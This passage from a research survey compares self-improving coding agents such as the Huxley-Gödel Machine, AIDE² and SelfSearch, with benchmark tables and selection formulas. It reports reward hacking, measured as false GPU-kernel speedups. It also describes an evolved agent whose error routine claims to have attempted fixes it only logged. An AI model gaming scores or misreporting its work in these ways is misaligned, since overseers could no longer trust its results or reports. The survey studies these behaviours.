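The fixed version may also have slowed down because its task got harder. Successful agents accumulated features, so their code got longer, while the starting agent still had to overwrite whole files to change them. An evolved agent with a better editing tool could handle the longer files. In that case, self-editing would have helped the system keep working as its code grew more complex, which is valuable but not the same as improving at an increasing rate.

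The full system's scores do not show acceleration either. If the agents' numbers follow the order in which they were created, the best lineage gained 20.5 points in the first 24 iterations, reaching 40.5%, and 9.5 points in the remaining 56. Because the benchmark has a maximum score, these shrinking gains don't prove that the editors had stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have made further progress.

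A swap test would give clearer evidence. The starting agent and the best agent would each edit the same parents, with the same instructions from o1, and the experimenter would compare the children. Zhang and colleagues do not report one. The experimenter would need about 100 children from each editor to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 51.3% and 32.5% working children. At the prices they list, running all 200 children on 60 tasks would cost about $70,000 on SWE-bench and about $1,000 on Polyglot.

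## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: choosing parents by their descendants

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine favor parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coding agent will also have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's score is only weakly related to how well its descendants do. A mediocre agent can have descendants that score well above those of a high-scoring agent. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore rates a possible parent by the results of its whole clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades in 1957.

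### How well scores predict descendants

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems and then examined the finished family trees. For each agent, they found the highest score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then calculated how closely this correlated with the measure that each system uses to rate parents, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
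|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: pooled results of the branch | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the new measure is only slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

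The pooled results of a branch include those of its best member, so using them to predict that member's score would be circular. Wang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the agent's own tests and the whole branch, starting at one of its children, that contained the best descendant. The prediction uses only the agent's other children and their descendants, so it can't be made for an agent with only one child.

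Some of the mismatch may be noise. The best agents in the SWE-bench runs scored only 10 to 17 points higher than the starting agent, and each score had a standard error of about 6 points. Even if coding ability fully determined how good an agent's descendants would be, such a noisy measurement would predict their quality poorly. The three correlations also come from three different trees. In each tree, the agents the system rated highly tended to get more children, and the best of many children usually scores higher than the best of a few.

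### Clade metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues call the quantity they want to know clade metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent a in the current family tree T, it is:

CMP(T, a) = E[ U( argmax Score(a′) ) ], over all a′ in C(T_B, a)

T_B is the tree when the budget B runs out, and C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that tree. Score is the rule for picking a final agent, argmax gives the agent with the highest score, and U is the share of tasks that agent can solve. E is the average over all the ways the rest of the run could go. If the search can always identify its best agent, the formula simplifies to the expected highest U in the clade. For example, if a clade is equally likely to end up with a best agent that solves 50% or 70% of tasks, its CMP is 60%.

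This quantity depends on events that haven't happened yet, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

Pooling extends the comparison beyond one generation of offspring, the limit that kept evolved mutation rates too low. It also provides more data than any single agent's score. But CMP depends on the best agent a branch will eventually contain, while the estimate averages over the agents it contains now. Several poor children therefore lower the estimate, even if one excellent child would be enough to give the branch a high CMP. The system reduces this mismatch by testing stronger agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

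### When the highest scorer is the wrong parent

In this invented family tree, the starting agent A has two children, B and C, which each have two children of their own:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Own score | Branch tests passed | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 8 of 20 | 40% | 66 of 150 | 44% |
| B | A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| B1 | B | 4 of 20 | 20% | 4 of 20 | 20% |
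| B2 | B | 6 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| C | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 36 of 70 | 51% |
| C1 | C | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| C2 | C | 17 of 30 | 57% | 17 of 30 | 57% |

B has the highest score, so SICA would choose it as the next parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would give B almost three times the weight of C. But both of B's attempts to improve itself made it much worse, while both of C's children are much better than C. The branch scores therefore rank B below C and both of C's children.

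The estimate in this example also differs from CMP as defined. An agent belongs to its own clade, so if B really solves 60% of tasks and the search can detect this, B's CMP is at least 60%, however bad its children are. The estimate is only 37%. The lower figure may be more useful for choosing a parent, because the search already has B and the choice depends on whether another child of B is likely to be good.

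A new agent such as C2 has no descendants, so its branch score is its own score. The system has to create some children from C2 before the branch score can show whether C2 is a good parent.

### Testing an old agent or creating a new one

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent as soon as they create it. An agent that fails its first nine tasks may still get more, while a promising older agent gets none. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead decides at every step whether to create an agent or to test an existing one on a single task. If N is the number of tests so far, it creates an agent whenever

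N^0.6 ≥ the number of agents in the tree

and otherwise runs a test. With 10 agents, it creates the next one once it has run 47 tests. With 20 agents, it waits until it has run 148. New agents become rarer as the tree grows, so the average number of tests per agent rises.

To choose which agent to test, the system uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among uncertain options. It draws a random success rate for each agent from a distribution based on its record, and tests the agent with the highest draw:

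draw for agent a ~ Beta(τ(1 + tests passed), τ(1 + tests failed))

Draws for an agent with few tests vary widely, so the search still sometimes picks it after a bad start. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and reaches 2 when half the budget is spent. As τ rises, the draws cluster more tightly around the observed success rates. The search therefore explores more at first and later concentrates on the agents that look best.

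The system chooses parents the same way, but uses the totals for each agent's branch. In the family tree above, with τ at 1, B's draw would beat C's about 90% of the time using each agent's own record, but only about 5% of the time using branch totals.

At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its success rate. This makes it less likely to pick an agent that has passed all its tests but taken only four.

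### What the proof establishes

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, is one of the developers of the new system. He and his co-authors prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. They make these assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent matters, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result doesn't depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
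- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- The machine's axioms fully describe the utility function.

The machine in this setting considers two agents at a time, a parent and its child. It keeps one as the next parent, which produces a new child, and permanently discards the other. When the budget runs out, it must return the current parent or child. The final agent is therefore either the agent the machine keeps now or one of that agent's descendants, so the expected quality of the final agent, if the machine keeps agent a, is exactly the CMP of a. A machine that could look up both agents' CMPs and keep the agent with the higher one would make the best choice at every step, as the Gödel machine does using proofs.

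Assuming that proofs are free removes one of the main difficulties of the original problem, where time spent searching for a proof was time not spent earning rewards. The theorem also applies to exact CMP values, and Wang and colleagues give no bound on how far the pooled pass rate can be from them. Unlike the theorem's setting, their actual system keeps every agent in an archive, so its final agent may come from a different branch than the parent it has just chosen. The best parent is then the one that most improves the expected result of the whole tree, a quantity that Wang and colleagues call "global metaproductivity" but consider too hard to estimate.

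### Results with the same number of tests

Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and up to 800 tests on subsets of the two benchmarks, each with about 60 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 edited the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, they used a large and a small version of the open model Qwen3-Coder.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
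|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on each. Wang and colleagues report one result per system and benchmark, and such small differences could easily be luck. The comparison with SICA on SWE-bench Verified is uneven, because SICA's run broke down after 360 tests when its inputs became too long for the model.

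The time savings are much larger, but they don't all come from choosing better parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also starts a new test or edit whenever a processor becomes free, which reduces waiting.

The methods also make different numbers of edits for the same number of tests. Under its own rule, the Huxley-Gödel Machine creates about 55 agents in 800 tests. SICA tests every new agent on all the tasks, so 800 tests are enough for only about 13. Wang and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the flexible testing but chooses parents by their own scores, so it is unclear how much the clade measure contributed.

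In a larger run, the system used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It started with an agent whose only tool ran shell commands, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. That was higher than the score of any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

Wang and colleagues then tried the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks that are also in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system. With GPT-5, it solved 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each lead over SWE-agent is a single task. The gain of 11 tasks over the starting agent is better evidence that the changes carry over to new problems. Wang and colleagues did not report the starting agent's score with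 GPT-5, so we can't tell how much the evolved scaffold contributed to the result with that model. On the newer SWE-bench-Live Lite, the evolved agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with the previous record of 24.7%.

### Better choices or better improvers

These results could mean that the search got better at choosing among the agents it had, or that the agents got better at improving agents. The clade measure can't distinguish the two. Each agent edits its own code, so a successful branch may have started with a good editor or with code that was easy to improve.

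Chen and colleagues note that clade metaproductivity is related to a swap test, since both are based on how successors perform. But a swap test requires a shared starting agent, which a family tree normally lacks.

A branch's record can be useful even when all agents are equally good editors and equally easy to improve, because children inherit most of their parent's code and their results give extra information about how good that code is. In that case, the clade measure would be a less noisy version of the benchmark score.

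The Huxley-Gödel Machine differs from the earlier systems in how it picks parents and allocates tests, and people wrote both rules. Better choices under these rules can explain its measured advantage. Wang and colleagues report no swap test and no run in which the starting agent makes all the edits.

They describe one evolved agent that modified itself several times when asked to do so once, which they see as a possible route to ever higher levels of self-improvement. The code they print is less impressive, because the error-fixing routine it adds only records what it "would attempt", such as installing a missing module, and then reports that it has attempted a fix. The agent already had the loop that lets it revise its work after a failed test.

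### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing failures before editing

A search that picks the right parent can still waste the edit by misdiagnosing what is wrong with it. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and tests, but changes the evidence that an agent sees before editing. It has three kinds of edit:

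| Edit | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One failed attempt by the agent, as in the earlier systems | 0.10 |
| Reaction-norm mutation | The agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure | 0.45 |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Attempts by two agents from different lines at the same task, at least one of them a failure | 0.45 |

The system chooses at random among the kinds of edit for which it has the evidence, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The comparisons use records of earlier tests, so they require no extra tests.

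In hybridization, an agent that failed a task studies its own attempt and the attempt of an agent that solved it, then edits itself without copying the other agent's code. In one run, an agent had learned to match exactly the names, values and error messages that a task's tests required. It solved a JavaScript task about chess queens that an agent in another line had failed. The failing line then produced a child by hybridization that also solved the task.

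Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparison should help. Suppose that an agent has L features and each task depends on k of them. The agent fails a task if any of those k features is defective. When a single defect causes the failure, an editor that picks one of the k features at random finds it with probability 1/k. If the same defect causes failures on two tasks, the editor only has to consider the features that both tasks need. The expected number of these is:

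1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1)

With L = 100 and k = 5, the editor has about 1.2 candidates to consider instead of 5, so its chance of picking the right one rises from 20% to at least 86%. This assumes that the two failures have the same cause and that the model can work out which features they share. In simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed much smaller advantages, at most doubling the success rate, and the benefit disappeared when they assumed no advantage.

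They then compared the two systems using the same starting agents, with 200 tests and 24 edits in each run. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B except where the table names another:

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
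| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3-Coder-Next | Same benchmark and model | 33.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine did better in every row. These tests used subsets of about 60 tasks, so its lead on SWE-bench Verified was only three tasks with the main model and one with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Its lead of nine tasks on Polyglot is harder to attribute to the choice of tasks. The evolved agent did equally well on the full Polyglot benchmark, solving 210 of 225 tasks.

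But luck during the search could account for part of that lead. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chose its final Polyglot agent based on only 14 tests, while the Mendel Gödel Machine used 35. When Liu and colleagues removed hybridization but let the system keep comparing an agent's failures across tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine's score fell to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. With hybridization but without those comparisons, it scored 79.7%. Either the two techniques work much better together than alone, or results vary a lot from run to run.

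The three kinds of edit and their weights stay fixed throughout the search, so the agents can't improve how the system selects evidence for them. In their theoretical model, Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a clearer diagnosis, not a stronger editor.

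## AIDE² and SelfSearch: two tests from 2026 of agents improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine score agents on coding tasks, on the assumption that agents that code better will also be better at editing agents. Two systems from 2026 guide the search differently. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, scores agents on research tasks that require improving a program step by step. SelfSearch, from Seoul National University, gives agents no tasks or scores while they evolve and relies on what they learn from editing themselves.

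### Research on a research agent

AIDE² has an inner agent and an outer agent. The inner agent receives a working program and a way to measure its performance, and tries to improve the program. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style optimization problems, and improving the scaffolds of AI agents. The outer agent does similar work, but the program it tries to improve is the inner agent.

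*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes each step of the outer loop:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best version so far.
2. The new version works on each task, and sees a public score for each attempt. It stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which must cover both the model's fees and the cost of running its programs.
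3. It picks one program per task to hand in.
4. The system scores these programs on private data that the new version has never seen. The average is the version's grade.
5. If the grade beats the record, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent rewrites next. If not, the outer agent goes back to the previous best.

Like STOP's meta-utility, this grade rates an improver by the programs it improves. The fixed budget prevents a version from winning by spending more, as agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could. In AIDE², proposals to combine several answers by majority vote never survived, because the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

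The private scores also mattered, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score. But the outer agent sees the private grades, so over many steps the search could still adapt to the particular tasks used to compute them.

The outer agent did not change during the main run. It was Weco's production agent, which people at the company had developed over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited in the next step, but no rewrite replaced the outer agent as the editor. In this respect, the run resembled the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed meta agent.

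### Seven improvements in eight days

The run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven set a new record, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-tuned production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. The records did not come faster as the run went on, but there was little reason to expect them to, since the editor stayed the same.

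The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. Version 85, the last to set a record, divides its effort among five broad strategies, from cautious changes to aggressive rewrites. It favors those that have worked well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it also continues from its best program with a different strategy. It replaces the full history with a short summary, which makes a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and allows more attempts when money is the limit.

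Some of the accepted code does nothing useful. Version 85 has a rule to avoid choosing a program that scored well by luck, but when Weco's researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which program was chosen. Noise also makes some rejections doubtful. One rejected proposal judged programs by the results of their descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents. It scored only 0.004 below the current best, well within the usual variation between runs.

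Version 85 also repairs a fault in the evaluation. The private scoring script for one task failed on every test case if any single case failed. Weco's researchers note that AIDE² repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But a repair like this can raise a version's grade without making it a better researcher, so results from outside the run are more informative.

### Results on unseen benchmarks

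Weco's researchers tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in selection. ALE-Bench has optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the run. Higher scores are better on all four:

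| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved versions beat the starting agent on every test, so the search had found methods that work beyond its own tasks. Version 85 leads the human-tuned agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, but by only about one standard error on MLE-Bench and almost nothing on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The evolved versions found the same kind of numerical change in every run, while the other two agents each found a comparable one in at most one run.

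On ALE-Bench, the human-tuned agent did no better than the starting agent, so two years of tuning had apparently not helped with problems of this kind. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, where the tuning had helped, the search roughly matched the human-tuned agent or did slightly better. FML-Bench also limited the number of steps instead of the cost, so shorter prompts did not allow extra attempts.

None of the four benchmarks tests the third kind of task in the run, improving AI agents' scaffolds, which is the kind closest to what an outer agent does.

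### Fewer false gains

Agents sometimes raise a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. To measure this, Weco's researchers had each agent speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then tested the kernels in real training programs. They counted a gain as false if a kernel seemed more than 2% faster by itself but crashed or lost over half of that speedup in training.

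The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate of false gains was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-tuned agent. Version 85 had false gains on about nine fewer combinations than the starting agent, but only about three fewer than the human-tuned agent, a difference that could easily be luck.

The run included no kernel tasks, and its grade did not measure false gains directly. But a version that chose programs with misleading public scores would tend to get a worse private grade, so selection probably worked against false gains indirectly. Version 85 also includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that a hidden score will decide the result. Weco's researchers did not determine which rewrites caused the change.

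### An improved agent in the outer position

Weco's researchers then ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent would also be a better outer agent. They started six new searches from version 47, each with 50 steps. Version 47 did the editing in three of them, and the human-tuned agent did it in the other three.

The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 as the editor and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were only three searches for each editor, and they say that a decisive test would be too expensive. The test therefore did not show that version 47 was better at improving agents than the agent that had produced it.

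The final grades may not distinguish the editors well. In the original run, the human-tuned agent had also continued from version 47 and reached 0.778. If searches from version 47 usually level off near 0.78, a better editor would get there sooner without finishing much higher. The difference between 20 and 40 steps would then be a more useful measurement, and more runs could confirm or refute it.

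This swap test compared version 47 with an earlier improver that did not come from the search. Version 47 descends from the starting agent, which was never used in the outer position. If the starting agent is a much worse editor than version 47, then the search did improve its improver, to about the level people had reached by hand. Three more searches with the starting agent as the editor would have tested this.

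### Weco's four levels

Weco published a scale of recursive self-improvement in July 2026, which iCompaas' *RSI Lab* summarizes:

| Level | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegation | The system does the research by itself, but improves itself more slowly than people would |
| 1 | Net positive | It improves itself more efficiently than people improving the same system by hand |
| 2 | Ignition | A newer version is a better improver than the one before, on the same budget |
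| 3 | Inflection | Gains grow even though the effort stays the same |

Weco claims Level 1 but not Level 2 for AIDE². It rates the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine as probably Level 0. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes the developers as saying "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

A swap test measures Level 2, and Level 3 is close to compounding returns. Level 1 differs from both because it compares the search with people. A search can meet it with an improver that never changes, as AIDE² did. A search could also get better at improving while remaining slower than people, meeting Level 2 but not Level 1. The Level 1 comparison isn't entirely between machine and human work, since the improver that wrote all 99 rewrites was itself the product of those two years of human tuning.

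Level 3 remains hypothetical. Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found some systems that can improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none whose improvement reliably accelerates.

### SelfSearch: learning from the last edit

Grading every version on a set of tasks is expensive and ties the search to those tasks. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tried searching without grades. They reasoned that an agent editing itself has to read unfamiliar code, work out why something failed, make a change and check it, and that these skills are also useful in ordinary coding.

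Their starting agent is adapted from the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and can likewise only overwrite whole files. The same agent solves tasks and edits itself, with a frozen model. Each round of self-editing is an "episode":

(Bₖ₊₁, eₖ) = SelfImprove(Bₖ; Eₖ, d)

Here Bₖ is the current agent, Eₖ is a set of records from earlier episodes, and d is a short instruction about the kind of change to look for. The agent receives an editable copy of its code and reads the records for signs of trouble, such as a failed edit. It changes the copy and runs its own checks, and the copy then becomes the next agent, Bₖ₊₁. The system also saves a new record, eₖ, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, and the changes to the code.

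The search runs two lines of agents side by side for ten generations. Agents in the "capability" line are told to create new tools that overcome a limitation, while those in the "adaptive" line are told to find better ways to change course when a plan fails. Each agent sees the latest records from both lines, so it can copy good ideas from the other line. The starting agent provides the first records by editing itself once under each instruction. The system keeps these records but discards the edited code.

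SelfSearch does not use selection, so each new agent replaces its parent whether it is better or worse. A similar rule worked badly in the Darwin Gödel Machine when it ran without an archive, but SelfSearch used much stronger models, and its agents could read the results of earlier edits.

People still gave the search some direction. Yang and colleagues revised the prompts after reading what agents did in trial searches, though without testing those agents on benchmarks. They also gave the two model families different goals. In the prompt for GPT-5.6, they asked for an agent that was better at improving agents, while in the one for DeepSeek V4, they put ordinary tasks first.

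### What the agents built

In the GPT search, the agents soon gave themselves tools to replace an exact piece of text and to view selected lines of a file. The Darwin Gödel Machine had found the same two features by testing agents on benchmarks, so a model evidently doesn't need scores to identify that an agent lacks them.

The agents then turned to the long, hard-to-read records, a problem that arises only in self-editing. In generation 6, the adaptive line built a tool for reading them, and the capability line copied it in generation 7. Using this tool, an agent found that several short excerpts could still add up to an oversized response, so generation 8 limited the total length. Later generations added filters and linked each result to the action that had produced it.

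This is a clear case of variation machinery improving, because each version of the reader helped the agents study the records from which they made the next one. When Yang and colleagues tested the final GPT agents on 269 benchmark tasks, neither agent used the reader, so selection on benchmark scores would not have favored it. But this also means the agents spent much of the second half of the search on a tool that didn't help with ordinary tasks.

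### Results without task rewards

Yang and colleagues tested only the last agent in each line, so they could not pick a lucky one from the middle of the search. The SWE-bench Multilingual tasks cover eight programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has tasks for the command line. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Models | Benchmark | Starting agent | Capability line | Adaptive line | Average of both lines |
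|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

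The average rose in all six cases, by between 1.2 and 7.3 percentage points. Of the 12 individual results, ten rose, one stayed the same and one fell. The individual results are less reliable than the averages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, the adaptive DeepSeek agent gained 5.0 points by solving three more tasks out of 60, while the capability agent solved one fewer than the starting agent.

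The same adaptive agent also cost 38.5% less to run than the starting agent on the 39 tasks that both solved. Excluding other tasks prevents an agent from appearing cheaper because it gave up early on hard ones. By the same measure, the DeepSeek agents saved 16.5% to 52.9% across the three benchmarks. The GPT agents saved less, and one became slightly more expensive on Terminal-Bench.

The whole DeepSeek search cost $4.03 in model fees. With more reasoning and looser limits, its capability agent solved 82.0% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. This matched Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

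Yang and colleagues also ran two ordinary searches that tested each new agent on ten tasks and kept the best. These cost more than SelfSearch and did about equally well. But with only ten tasks, each one was worth 10 points, so the searches had little reliable information for choosing between agents. SelfSearch might compare less well with a search that ran more tests.

### Whether the practice made better editors

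To find out whether it mattered that the editor evolved, Yang and colleagues repeated the search with the starting agent making every edit. It still read the latest records and worked on the latest code. In a second variation, the agents edited themselves but could not see any records. The figures are averages of the two lines on SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
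| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full version did best with both families of models, as would be expected if practice produces better editors. But it solved just 4 more tasks than the fixed editor in 240 attempts with GPT, and 7 more in 240 with DeepSeek. The experiment ran one search per version, and Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

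The results also don't show when the agents improved. Yang and colleagues saved the agents from every generation but report scores only for the first and last. The early file-editing tools could account for most of the gain, in which case the search had nearly stalled by the end, or the later changes could have contributed just as much.

AIDE² measures how well its agents improve programs and gives strong evidence that this ability rose on a fixed budget, but the improved agents did no editing in the main run. In SelfSearch, the improved agents do all the editing, but the tests measure only how well they solve tasks. Yang and colleagues report no swap test and no direct score for the quality of an agent's edits.

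A swap test between the first and last agents would be fairly inexpensive with SelfSearch. The DeepSeek search ran 22 episodes for $4.03, or about 18 cents each. If each of the two agents made 100 edits and every resulting agent attempted the 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model fees would be roughly $500, far less than a similar test of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench would have cost.

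## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Escher-Loop: letting the evaluation change too

Most of the systems above choose between candidates with a test that stays the same throughout the run, as Promptbreeder does with its fitness function. Such a test can stop a search even if the improver is still getting better, because good changes and neutral ones end up with almost the same scores.

### How a nearly solved test stops being useful

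Suppose that an agent edits itself twice. The first edit produces child A, which fails half as often as its parent. The second produces child B, which is no better than its parent. The search gives each child 50 tasks and keeps the one with the higher score. The outcome depends on how much the parent could already solve:

| True pass rate of parent and B | True pass rate of A | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
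|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 96% | 98% | 61% | 21% | 18% |

The edit that produced A removes half of the failures in both rows. But telling the children apart takes about 55 tasks each in the first row and about 1,140 in the second, by the sample-size formula used earlier for swap tests. Even an editor that removed three quarters of the failures in the second row would produce a child that passes only 1.5 more tasks than its parent on average, so second-order selection weakens too.

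Many real benchmarks have reached this point. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates them on a saturation index, where a high score means a benchmark can barely separate models. In February 2026, MATH-500 scored 0.92, and differences between models on it were no longer statistically meaningful. LiveCodeBench, which SICA used, scored 0.77.

A language model that acts as a judge can saturate as well. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which agents wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. In a companion post, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), they report that long searches with a fixed evaluation stalled because every candidate looked about the same.

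### Evolving the evaluator along with the agent

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, developed at the University of Cambridge with NVIDIA and other partners, also evolves the evaluator. Its name comes from a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because the species around them do.

The system keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and tests, but each candidate is now a workspace with several parts. In the paper-writing search, these are a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit the whole workspace, including itself. The search proceeds in "epochs":

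1. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges the papers of every writer.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system compares this reviewer with reviewers from other workspaces. It tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. The reviewer with the best record on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that the old one gave and recalculates the totals for each branch. It keeps results that did not depend on the reviewer.

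The comparison in step 2 uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, the 5% point of a Beta distribution based on its record. For example, a reviewer that judged 40 of 50 papers correctly gets an estimate of about 69%. A challenger that judged 9 of 10 correctly gets only about 64%, so it would not take over until it had done well on more papers.

Deleting the old scores in step 4 keeps the remaining ones comparable, because they all come from the same reviewer. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of the agents. With deletion, the ranking changed permanently, although the best line of descent survived.

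Rescoring agents takes a lot of compute, so the system allows changes only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations, and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, it therefore redoes at most 16,383 scores. Allowing a change after every evaluation could require redoing about 75 million.

Scores from different epochs are still not comparable. They typically drop when a stricter reviewer takes over and then climb again. A rise within one epoch therefore doesn't show how much the agents have improved over the whole run, and measuring that requires a separate test.

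### Gains over a fixed evaluator

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a search over self-editing agents that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search rules and a fixed evaluator. The last column gives the tokens, or pieces of text processed by the models, that each search had used when it found the agent in question:

| Task | Measure | HGM-H | Red Queen | Tokens, HGM-H and Red Queen |
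|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 429 million, 587 million |
| Paper writing | Papers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% | 42.5 million, 44.6 million |
| Paper writing, later agent | Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | 42.5 million, 221.8 million |
| Proof writing | Average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 21.5 million, 37.9 million |
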